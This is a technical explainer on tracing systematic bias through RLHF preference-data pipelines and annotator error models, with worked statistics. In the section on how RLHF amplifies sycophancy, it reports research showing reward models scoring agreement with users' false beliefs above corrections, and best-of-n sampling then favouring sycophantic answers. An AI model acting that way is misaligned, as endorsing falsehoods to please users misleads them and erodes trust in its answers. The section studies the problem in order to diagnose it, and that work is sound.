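# Tracing systematic bias through multi-stage preference data and reward modelling pipelines

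## How preference data becomes a reward model, and how bias differs from noise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgements of its answers. Once a model has learned to predict text, its developers ask annotators to read a prompt and two candidate responses and record which response is better. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair. The developers use many such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses, and then use the scores to train the language model. They rely on comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but most people can pick the better of two answers.

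Each pair of responses passes through a series of stages before it reaches the reward model, so hardly any label comes straight from one person's judgement. A stage is any step that creates, changes, selects or combines pairs or labels. Any stage can bias the data towards one kind of response, such as longer responses or ones that agree with the user. A developer who inspects the finished dataset may see that longer responses win too often but not know which stage caused this.

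### One pair through the pipeline

HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, is unusually well documented. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) drew the prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, one for coding and non-English prompts and the other for general and scientific ones. Seventeen language models wrote the responses, with two different models answering each prompt. Three to five annotators then compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but annotators could reject both responses. They followed a rubric, a set of written criteria for judging responses. Under it, they sought enough comments in code and, for non-English prompts, penalised answers in the wrong language.

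The team then discarded any sample that even one annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining sample, they kept the three scores that agreed most closely, dropped the sample if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged and rounded them. For example, if five annotators give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the closest three are 2, 2 and 1. Their average is 1.67, so the pair enters the dataset as a 2, meaning the second response is better. The final label doesn't show that two of the five annotators preferred the first response.

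HelpSteer3's annotators could search the web but not consult a language model. Other pipelines use model-assisted labelling, in which an AI model proposes, checks or supplies the label. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from 40 million public preference pairs. Human annotators verified a small portion, using a guideline that a language model had drafted for each pair. Language models labelled a larger portion, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team used no human annotators for most of the data. The best reward model so far scored each pair; if its scores matched the existing label, the team kept the label, and if not, language models relabelled the pair. The team also compared the original labels with the scores of a second reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. About 26 million pairs remained, and one experimental model was also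 trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

The team built this pipeline carefully, and its best reward models beat every open competitor on seven benchmarks. But an earlier reward model's scores helped decide what the later one learned from, so a bias in the earlier model could plausibly persist in the later one.

Such choices also affect later models when developers reuse preference data or reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, took its rewards from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model instead of collecting its own labels. NVIDIA used HelpSteer3 pairs in training two later models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that by 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the data were collected, and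 that many new teams use AI feedback or off-the-shelf reward models. Someone who notices a bias in a language model may therefore be several organisations away from the stage that caused it.

### From labels to scores

Most reward models learn through the Bradley–Terry model, a rule that ties the probability of a preference to a difference in scores. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

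P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward model's score, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the matching training loss. Each pair contributes

log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))),

and training adjusts the scores to make the sum over all pairs as small as possible.

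Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model's probability that an annotator prefers A is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the annotator chooses A, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the annotator chooses B, it adds 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. Now suppose 100 annotators label this pair and 75 choose A. The loss is smallest when σ of the difference equals 0.75, which means a difference of log(75/25) ≈ 1.10. The reward model therefore learns to reproduce the win rate in its data, regardless of what produced that win rate.

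Real datasets rarely repeat a pair a hundred times, but the reward model combines evidence from similar pairs. A small bias that recurs across thousands of different pairs can therefore affect its scores just as repeated labels on one pair would.

### Which stages change what

A preference dataset has three ingredients, and Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, a paper that mainly offers a method for discovering which features of responses annotators reward, write them as a product:

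Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, two responses).

Prompt selection affects the first factor. Response generation affects the second and limits every later stage. For example, if both responses in every pair take a secular view, no annotator can express a preference between secular and traditional values. Annotators, rubric edits, AI suggestions and aggregation all affect the third factor.

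A filter that uses only the prompt changes only the first factor, but one that uses the label can change all three without altering any labels. For example, annotators might compare 1,000 pairs of one long and one short response and choose the long one in exactly 500. An older reward model gives the long response the higher score in 70% of pairs, regardless of which one the annotators chose. If the filter keeps only the pairs where label and score agree, 350 wins for the long response remain and 150 for the short one, so the long response's win rate rises from 50% to 70%.

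Some pipelines mix the factors from the start. For part of its training data, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gave a strong model a slightly off-topic prompt and paired its answer, as the bad response, with a good response from a weaker model. This procedure fixed the labels when the responses were generated.

The factorisation is useful mostly because it shows which comparisons can isolate a cause. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) started with 155,577 human-labelled pairs from Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. It then created a second dataset by keeping every prompt and response but replacing the human labels with those of an AI judge, a language model that labels or scores responses. Any difference between the two datasets must come from the label factor.

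In HelpSteer3, the English and coding annotators, who worked for the vendor Scale AI, mostly gave scores near −2 or 2, indicating firm preferences, while the scores from the multilingual annotators, who worked for the vendor Translated, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train annotators differently. They also note that the multilingual prompts came from an older and possibly easier collection, so the responses may have actually differed less. Because both the vendor and the prompt source changed, we cannot separate their effects using the finished data.

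### Error that cancels and error that stays

An attribute is a named property of responses, such as length or agreement with the user. Directional bias is error that consistently favours responses with a particular attribute. Noise is error with no consistent direction.

Suppose that, for some class of prompts, the longer response should win exactly half the time. If annotators' errors are independent and favour neither the longer nor the shorter response, 100 labels give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Collecting more labels reduces the standard error to 0.5 points at 10,000 labels and 0.05 points at a million.

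Now let a fifth of the labels come from people working under some condition that raises their chance of picking the longer response by 15 points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the average that the reward model sees as

p₀ + f × δ = 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53,

where p₀ is the undisturbed probability, f the fraction of labels affected and δ the shift in each. The number of labels appears nowhere in the expression. With 100 labels the three-point shift is lost in the sampling error. With 10,000 it is six standard errors wide, and the dataset has become very precise about the wrong number.

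They worry that distressing work gradually changes which answers annotators reward, though they concede there is no direct evidence of this in preference labelling. The arithmetic holds for any persistent cause, whether or not the affected annotators err together, because correlation doesn't change the average shift. It does reduce the amount of information in the sample. In one of their illustrations, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Nobody has directly measured that correlation among RLHF annotators.

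Independent errors cancel only if they also centre on the true value, and errors from carelessness do not always do so. If annotators flip a fraction ε of labels at random, a true win rate p becomes p + ε(1 − 2p). With ε at 0.1, a response that should win 75% of the time wins 70%, and more data will not recover the missing five points. The better response still wins more often, and developers who know ε can correct for the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction to the training loss that divides by 1 − 2ε, so it fails at ε = 0.5, where the labels are random. An auditor who does not know ε may mistake the effect of random flips for a real preference. If short responses should win 75% of comparisons but win only 70%, the data show a five-point tilt towards length that did not come from annotators' preferences.

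Reward models can withstand a lot of random error. In the experiments of *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels still picked the better response 80% of the time on RewardBench, a common test set, close to its score with clean labels. It scored 76% with 50% random labels and 53%, about the level of guessing, with entirely random labels. The same model also held up under what the paper calls systematic shift, but that term refers to miscalibrated grades, so the result does not show that reward models withstand labels that favour a particular attribute. Real annotator errors are also not all random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports inconsistencies that vary with the framing of the prompt and the type of content, and averaging may not remove them.

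### Biased against what?

If longer responses win 60% of pairs, some or all of that preference may be because they are better. Measuring bias therefore requires an estimate of what the win rate should be. The practical way to get one is from reference labels, a small set that careful annotators make outside the pipeline. The bias is the share of pairs in the dataset won by the response with a given attribute, minus the same share in the reference set. If longer responses win 60% of pairs in the dataset and 54% in the reference set, the bias towards length is six percentage points.

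Much then depends on who makes the reference labels and what question they answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators might have. They might extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They might supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they might have some authority of their own to decide how the system behaves.

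Whether labels are faulty depends on the annotators' role. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a casual tone and 40% a formal one. If their job is to apply a house style that calls for formality, the majority is wrong, and in a consistent direction. If their job is to report what the public likes, the 60/40 split is the finding, and the minority has made no mistake. A majority vote would then introduce an error by recording every such pair as a win for the casual response. Coyne accordingly treats agreement between annotators as a fair check on quality when they apply the designers' standard or judge facts, but not when they stand in for a divided population. Halpern and colleagues observe that many deployed pipelines take the majority vote regardless and discard the split as noise.

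### How a small tilt grows

A small bias in preference data can grow large when developers train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, even with a penalty that holds the model near its starting point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a bias that moves a win rate from 0.50 to 0.53 moves the score difference by log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12. Let r be a response's score and β the strength of the optimisation, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the total to one. A score advantage of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of a response by e^(0.12β). If two responses start equally likely, the probability of the favoured one rises to 53% at β = 1, 77% at β = 10 and 92% at β = 20.

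Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of agreeing and correcting responses from the starting model, m₁ and m₀ the average of e^(βr) within each group, and Z the average over both. Training then changes the share of agreeing responses by

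p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

When optimisation is weak, the sign of the change in sycophancy depends only on m₁ − m₀, so sycophancy grows only if agreeing responses have the higher average score. The size of the change also depends on p₁ × p₀, so training has very little effect if the starting model almost never agrees with the falsehood. The gap in average score comes from the labels. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' preferences, the gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one.

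Responses that win most comparisons can still have a lower average score, because scores are measured in log-odds rather than win rates. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining 10% are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average score is about 0.1 lower than that of the corrections, because the few heavy losses lower the average more than the many narrow wins raise it. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when agreement wins nearly every comparison. They also show that strong optimisation can reverse the direction that the average scores suggest, since a few extremely high-scoring responses come to dominate m₁ or m₀. Measuring bias as a share of wins therefore gives a good first indication of what the reward model will learn, but does not guarantee it.

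They then looked for the gap in public reward models trained on human comparisons. They added a user's mistaken hint or challenge to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Next they sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

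This is good evidence for the second half of the chain, from reward to behaviour, but weaker evidence for the first, because the experiment began with finished reward models and did not trace their scores back to particular labels. The agreeing and correcting responses also came from different instructions, and the comparison did not control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may be due to style.

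Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt arises because, in some pipelines, the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to favour the answer that matches it. Lambert lists the same arrangement among the open questions in data collection. The conjecture is untested, but a developer could test it fairly cheaply by having other people label the same pairs.

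## Statistical models of individual annotators' errors

When several people label the same pairs, a developer can use their disagreements to estimate each annotator's biases without knowing the correct labels. For example, an annotator who chooses the longer response whenever the others are split is probably biased towards length. An error model estimates how strong such a bias is by inferring the true labels and each annotator's pattern of mistakes at the same time.

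### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the best-known model of annotator error in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate doctors' error rates in compiling patient records when nobody knew the patients' true answers. In their model, each item has one unobserved true class, and each class has a prevalence, the share of items that belong to it. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true class. The model assumes that annotators err independently once the true class is fixed, so its estimates can be badly wrong when annotators share a bias.

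For preference pairs, let the classes be "longer response better" and "shorter response better". Annotator 1 might have this confusion matrix:

| | Says "longer" | Says "shorter" |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shorter response is better | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Annotator 2 is right 80% of the time in both cases. Suppose the two classes are equally common, annotator 1 says "longer" and annotator 2 says "shorter". Bayes' rule multiplies each class's prevalence by the probability of the two answers:

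longer: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09

shorter: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16

Dividing 0.16 by the total of 0.25 gives a probability of 0.64 that the shorter response is better.

In practice the developer has only the labels and must estimate the matrices too. Dawid and Skene do this with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a rough guess at the true classes, such as the share of annotators who chose "longer" for each pair. It then uses these guesses to re-estimate the prevalences and every confusion matrix by counting. Uncertain pairs count fractionally, so the pair above would add 0.36 to the tally of times annotator 1 said "longer" correctly and 0.64 to the tally of times they said it wrongly. Next, the algorithm uses these estimates to apply Bayes' rule to every pair again, which updates the guesses. It repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

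The label that such a model finds most probable can differ from the majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, two of three annotators put an item in category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of only 0.11 because it is rare and both annotators often choose it wrongly.

An annotator who says "longer" 90% of the time, regardless of which response is better, has no effect on the result, because each of their labels multiplies the likelihoods of both classes by the same number. Annotator 1 favours "longer" but is still informative. They are six times as likely to say "shorter" when the shorter response is better (0.6 against 0.1), but only 2.25 times as likely to say "longer" when the longer one is (0.9 against 0.4). Annotator 2 is four times as likely to choose either response when it is better than when it is worse.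 When the two disagree, the model therefore favours the shorter response, with a probability of 0.64 if annotator 2 chose it and 0.60 if annotator 1 did.

The matrix also gives the annotator's bias as a share of wins. Annotator 1 labels 65% of these pairs "longer" when the correct figure is 50%, a bias of 15 percentage points. But this number depends on which pairs the annotator received. If longer responses were better in 80% of pairs, the same confusion matrix would give a bias of zero, because the wrong labels in each direction would cancel and annotator 1 would label 80% of pairs "longer". When annotators have worked on different batches, a developer should compare their matrices rather than their win shares.

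### Coding labels by attribute

Annotation tools usually record whether the first or second response won, as HelpSteer3 does. A Dawid–Skene model fitted to these labels would not detect annotator 1's bias at all.

Suppose the tool shuffles the responses, so that the longer one appears on the left half the time. When the left response is better, it is the longer one in half of the cases, and annotator 1 picks it with probability 0.9. In the other half it is the shorter one, and annotator 1 picks it with probability 0.6. The average is 0.75, and it is the same when the right response is better. If the labels are coded by position, annotator 1 therefore appears unbiased, with an accuracy of 75%.

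This also changes the inferred labels. The position-coded model treats annotator 1 as even-handed and 75% accurate, and so gives annotator 1 less weight than annotator 2. Its inferred label therefore matches annotator 2's in every disagreement. If annotator 2 says "longer" and annotator 1 says "shorter", the position-coded model infers that the longer response is better, with probability 0.57. The length-coded model infers that the shorter one is better, with probability 0.60.

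The developer therefore has to recode the labels and refit the model for each suspected attribute. An error model can measure only the biases that somebody thought to code. Movva and colleagues' method for discovering which features annotators reward could supply candidate attributes.

### What GLAD and MACE add

Dawid and Skene give an annotator the same error rates on every item, but some pairs are much harder to judge than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gave each item a difficulty as well. In their model, GLAD, the probability that annotator k labels item j correctly is

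σ(αₖ × βⱼ),

where α is the annotator's ability and β is larger for easier items. An annotator with α = 0 is guessing. A negative α means that the annotator tends to give the opposite of the truth, and the model then reverses those labels.

In one simulation, 50 annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD inferred the wrong label for 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene for 8.4% and a majority vote for 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but this is probably reversed, because a majority vote would almost never fail with so many good annotators. In a test with real photographs, annotators classified 160 smiles as genuine or social. GLAD agreed with two certified experts 78% of the time and the majority vote 72%.

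GLAD is less useful than Dawid and Skene's model for tracing bias, though, because it gives each annotator a single ability score that applies equally whether the longer or the shorter response is better. Annotator 1 would just appear moderately able. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) instead start from Dawid and Skene's separate error rates and add item effects, including difficulty and how easily annotators can guess the answer. They argue that ignoring such effects biases any model later trained on the labels.

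*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced a model, MACE, that describes each annotator by a credibility and a habit. Annotators give the true label with a probability equal to their credibility, and otherwise answer from a personal habit that ignores the item. Annotator 1's confusion matrix translates into a credibility of 0.5 and a habit of choosing the longer response 80% of the time. Annotator 2 has a credibility of 0.6 and otherwise chooses either response with equal probability. With two classes, this description is equivalent to the confusion matrix for any annotator who does better than chance, but it is easier to act on because it separates how often annotators ignore the item from which response they favour when they do.

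MACE also gives every class the same prior probability, as Paun, Carpenter and colleagues describe it in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, whereas Dawid and Skene estimate the prevalence from the data. If longer responses really are better in 65% of pairs, the equal prior can lead MACE to attribute some of their deserved wins to annotators' habits.

Paun and colleagues compared six error models on four datasets. Models that described annotators individually generally did better, although those that estimated each annotator in isolation could overfit. In one dataset, from an online game with 294 players, half the players had labelled 13 items or fewer, far too few to estimate a confusion matrix reliably. A hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene deals with this by pulling each annotator's error rates towards the group average, most strongly for those with few labels.

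### Models built on scores

All of these models assume that each pair has a right answer, but that assumption fails when annotators report their own preferences. The Bradley–Terry model does not require it, and several teams have added annotator parameters to that model.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues, in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give each annotator k a reliability ηₖ between 0 and 1. In their model, CrowdBT,

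P(k prefers A to B) = ηₖ × σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − ηₖ) × σ(s_B − s_A),

where s is the quality score of a response. At η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and at η = 0 the annotator's preferences are reversed. At η = 0.5 the probability is 0.5 whatever the scores.

When positions are shuffled, an annotator who always picks the response on the left agrees with the scores half the time. If the better response in every pair has a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.9, a choice that agrees with the scores has probability 0.1 + 0.8η, and a choice that disagrees has probability 0.9 − 0.8η. With equal numbers of both, the labels are most likely when these probabilities are equal, at η = 0.5. The annotator's labels then have no influence on the scores.

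Ignoring an annotator who never reads the responses does not harm the ranking. But to the developer, this annotator looks random, when their choices are perfectly predictable. As Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, CrowdBT's design prevents it from detecting biased annotators. The result can be worse when the bias is towards longer responses. If the longer response is clearly better in 70% of pairs, an annotator who always picks the longer one gets a reliability near 0.7 without reading either response.

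Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, put the bias into the equation. They code a choice Y as +1 for the left item and −1 for the right, and write

Y = s_left − s_right + γₖ + noise.

A positive γₖ means that annotator k favours the item on the left. The researchers assume that γ is zero for most annotators and try to identify the exceptions, but testing hundreds of annotators will flag some unbiased ones by chance. To limit these false flags, they give every annotator a decoy variable that has the same correlations with the rest of the data but no real effect. They flag an annotator whose own term enters the model well before its decoy does. They use the number of decoys that enter before the real terms to estimate how many flags are likely to be false, and set the cut-off to keep false flags at about 10% of the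 total. Finally, they re-estimate the scores with a position term for each flagged annotator.

In simulations with 150 annotators, 50 of them biased, the method found between 48 and 50 of the biased annotators on average, and 10 to 13% of the annotators it flagged were not biased. In one real dataset, 94 volunteers had judged which of two photographed people was older, and the method flagged 17 of the volunteers. One had clicked left all 63 times, and another had clicked left 213 times and right 66 times. Correcting for the flagged annotators brought the ranking of several closely matched photographs nearer to the true order of ages.

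In a dataset on image quality, the method flagged 20 annotators for one reference image. All of them were biased toward the left, and 13 had never clicked right. When the team went back to the crowdsourcing platform, they found that the left button was selected by default. The error model had correctly identified who produced the biased labels, but the interface had made those labels easy to produce, and replacing the 20 annotators would not have changed the default.

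The linear model shifts every choice of a biased annotator by the same amount. People who click left only when they are tired or unsure do not behave like that. For them Bugakova and colleagues, whose work drew on the search company Yandex's crowdsourcing platform, developed factorBT:

P(k prefers A to B) = σ(γₖ) × σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − σ(γₖ)) × σ(xₖ · rₖ).

With probability σ(γₖ), the annotator judges the pair on its merits. Otherwise the annotator reacts to features that should not matter. The vector xₖ lists these features for that comparison. Its position entry, for example, is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if A is on the right. The vector rₖ gives the strength and direction of the annotator's reaction to each feature. The model resembles MACE, except that scores replace the true labels and the annotator's habit depends on what the annotator sees. The annotator who always clicks left now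 gets a σ(γₖ) near zero and a large positive position entry in rₖ, whereas CrowdBT could only assign a reliability of 0.5.

The gain is larger for an annotator with mixed behaviour. Suppose an annotator judges 60% of pairs properly and clicks left in 95% of the rest, and the better response again has a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.9. This annotator picks the left response with probability 0.92 when it is better and 0.44 when it is worse. A click on the right is therefore seven times as likely when the right response is better, while a click on the left is only about twice as likely when the left response is better. FactorBT can give the right clicks nearly full weight and discount the left ones.

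How well does it recover such behaviour? In a simulation with 100 annotators, each making about 40 comparisons, the estimated quality scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. The share of pairs that annotators judged properly was also fairly well recovered, with a correlation of 0.81 for γ. For the reactions to the two irrelevant features, the correlations were only 0.50 and 0.47. At that volume the model cleans up the scores much better than it identifies which annotator has which bias, and the latter is what an investigation needs. (The paper also prints a ranking accuracy of 0.51, which is about chance and hard to square with the correlation of 0.92.)

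The results on real data are encouraging but uneven. In one dataset, 624 annotators had compared the reading difficulty of 490 texts. FactorBT produced the most accurate ranking and was the only model to stay stable as Bugakova and colleagues added simulated annotators who always chose the first text. The team also compared search results whose order of quality they knew in advance, such as Google's first page against Yandex's fifth. When they added annotators who always chose the left result, factorBT and the plain Bradley–Terry model both kept the right order throughout. In a second search dataset, half of the added annotators always chose left and half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and CrowdBT both got the order right, but CrowdBT was steadier, and the team has no explanation for that.

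### What the data must contain

Error models need overlapping labels. If two annotators label every pair, their answers form four patterns, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers. The Dawid–Skene model then has five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each annotator. With three annotators, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns, so three is the minimum unless reference labels supply the missing information. HelpSteer3 meets this requirement with three to five annotators per pair, but a pipeline that collects only one label per pair does not.

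Even then, the model fits equally well if it swaps the two classes and treats every annotator as usually choosing the wrong label, so the developer has to assume that most annotators do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model cannot tell correct labels from deliberately wrong ones when too many annotators are adversarial.

Models built on scores can also learn from responses that appear in several pairs, as the texts in the reading study did. In HelpSteer3 each prompt has two responses, so each response appears in only one pair and the models depend entirely on repeated labels for that pair. A developer could replace the separate score for each response with a reward model's score, which would pool evidence across prompts. But a reward model trained on the same labels may already have learned the bias.

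The data must also show who gave each label, and the pipeline must keep that record when it aggregates the labels. Once a pipeline has reduced five scores to one average, nobody can fit any of these models. The identifiers should cover machines as well as people, since Whitehill and colleagues note that a labeller can be an automatic classifier, and an AI judge can also have a confusion matrix. However, identifiers do not always establish the cause of an error. If an annotator worked under only one version of the rubric, the model will attribute the rubric's effect to the annotator.

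For factorBT and the linear model, the developer must also know in advance that the feature is irrelevant. Position qualifies because the tool randomly places each response on the left or right, so a response's position doesn't depend on its quality.

Length often fails this condition. A longer response may be better because it contains more, and its length stays with it wherever it appears. Suppose every annotator adds a bonus of b for each unit of length. Then

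s_A − s_B + b × (length_A − length_B) = (s_A + b × length_A) − (s_B + b × length_B).

The right-hand side is an ordinary difference between two scores, so the bonus is indistinguishable from quality. Labels alone can show that annotator 1 favours length more than annotator 2 does, but not which of them values length correctly. To determine that, the developer needs reference labels, or pairs in which extra length adds nothing, such as a response and a padded copy of it.

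Deleting all of a biased annotator's labels discards the informative ones too. Removing annotators because they disagree with their colleagues may also remove legitimate minority preferences. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) makes the related argument that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels.

### Recent checks on preference annotators

Recent work on preference annotators has concentrated on effort and precision. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, multiply the score difference by a precision parameter for each annotator:

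P(k prefers A to B) = F(γₖ × (s_A − s_B)),

where F can be the logistic function and γ now stands for precision. They prove that when annotators differ in reliability, this model estimates the scores with less variance, given enough data, than one that treats everyone alike. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use the same form for preference labels. Neither version has a directional term. When two responses are equally good, both predict an even split for every annotator, including one who would always take the longer response. A developer could add a term for the suspected attribute inside F, though the problem of separating length from quality would remain.

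Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator by a commitment level η, the share of pairs that the annotator judges carefully. On the rest the annotator flips a coin. They ask how many labels an expert must check to tell a committed annotator from a careless one, and the answer is discouraging. On three of four preference datasets it takes roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator, even for a test that knows how the whole population would split on each pair. (They used reward models to approximate those splits.)

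Most pairs are close calls, so agreement with an expert is a weak measure of an annotator's effort. If the annotator's population and the expert would each choose A with probability 0.7, a careful annotator agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, against 50% for someone flipping coins. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore propose showing annotators some pairs twice, which reveals far more about effort for the same number of checks. A careful annotator might give the same answer on 95% of repeats, while the coin-flipper would still do so on only 50%.

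Showing an annotator the same comparison twice measures the noise in their labels, but it doesn't detect consistent bias. An annotator who always picks the longer response will give the same answer both times. So will one who always clicks left, unless the tool swaps the responses the second time. A developer looking for directional bias still needs to compare the annotator's labels with those of other annotators or with reference labels.

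Golden questions, which are pairs with known answers that the developer hides among the ordinary ones, offer such a comparison. Liu, Cai and colleagues choose the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain. They then compared golden questions with the attention checks common in surveys, which tell people which option to select, in an experiment with 90 annotators on the recruitment platform Prolific. Annotators who answered every golden question correctly were more accurate on the ordinary pairs than those who missed at least one, and this gap was wider than the corresponding gap for attention checks.

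However, this way of choosing questions could hide a bias. If the reward model favours length, the pairs it is most certain about may be mostly ones in which the longer response wins. Suppose the longer response is correct in 45 of 50 golden questions. Annotator 1, who favours longer responses, would have an expected score of 87%, compared with 80% for annotator 2, who does not favour either length. If the longer response were correct in only half the questions, annotator 1's expected score would fall to 75%, while annotator 2's would stay at 80%. Developers who use golden questions to look for a directional bias should therefore include equal numbers of questions with each correct answer (here, longer and shorter) and report the error rate separately for each.

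## Bias that annotators or AI judges share

An error model finds a biased annotator by comparing that annotator's labels with everyone else's. If all the annotators share a bias, this comparison can't reveal it. Annotators may share a bias because they followed the same rubric, used the same interface or were equally tired, and AI judges may share one because their developers trained them on similar data. The shared bias makes the labels agree, so a developer who checks only agreement will think the labels are good.

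### Why agreement cannot reveal a common bias

Labels alone cannot separate quality from a length bonus that every annotator shares, and this remains true when each annotator k has a personal bonus bₖ:

P(k prefers A to B) = σ((s_A − s_B) + bₖ × (x_A − x_B)).

Here x is a response's length and bₖ is annotator k's bias toward longer responses. For any number c, adding c × x to every quality score and subtracting c from every bₖ leaves all the label probabilities unchanged. Three annotators with biases of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 therefore produce the same label probabilities as three with biases of 0, 0 and 0.3 would if longer responses really were better, with 0.5 × x added to each quality score.

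A developer can set the overall level of the bonuses by assumption. For example, Xu, Xiong and colleagues assumed that most annotators have no position bias. Such an assumption is wrong when most annotators share the bias.

Reference labels can be used to estimate the bias that annotators share. Suppose that, in pairs whose lengths differ by one unit, annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time and the reference labels favour it 50% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 and 0, so the shared bias towards longer responses is about 0.41.

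Developers can also separate a shared bias from quality when it affects only some judgements. Let e be 1 for judgements that the bias can affect and 0 for the rest, so that the extra term becomes b × e × (x_A − x_B). Adding c × x to the quality scores now changes the predictions for unexposed judgements, and no change to b can offset this. For example, a labelling tool might mark one response as recommended by an AI model. If the developer hides the mark from a random half of the annotators, and the recommended response wins 62% of the time with the mark and 55% without it, the mark caused the seven-point difference. Annotators always see a response's length, so to test for length bias the developer needs padded copies instead.

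In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for quality control, where a platform asks further judges whether an existing label is correct. In their model, a judge endorses a correct label with probability σ(w + d) and a wrong one with probability σ(−w + d). Here w is the judge's ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones, and d is the push towards the label from a shared bias, which applies only when that bias is active. If w = 1 and d = 2, judges without the bias endorse a correct label with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and judges with the bias endorse a wrong label with the same probability, since σ(−1 + 2) = σ(1).

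Further endorsements cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Suppose the label initially has a 70% chance of being correct and the bias independently has a 30% chance of being active. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, the posterior probability that the label is correct settles at 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84, however many judges the platform consults. A method that treats the judges as independent would push this probability towards 1, even though the label is wrong.

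Another source of labels helps if that source's bias is weaker relative to its ability. With w = 2 and d = 2, a new labeller would agree with a correct label 88% of the time and with a wrong, biased one only 50% of the time. But Yang and colleagues assume that the platform already knows w and d, and estimating them would normally take some labels known to be right or wrong.

### How a majority vote amplifies a shared bias

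Consider pairs in which the shorter response is better, and suppose each of five annotators wrongly favours the longer one with probability 0.6. Even if they err independently, the majority is wrong whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

A majority vote amplifies whichever answer each annotator is more likely to give. If five annotators each err independently with probability 0.6, the vote raises the error rate from 60% to 68%, and with 101 annotators it would reach about 98%. If each erred with probability 0.4 instead, five votes would cut the error rate to 32%.

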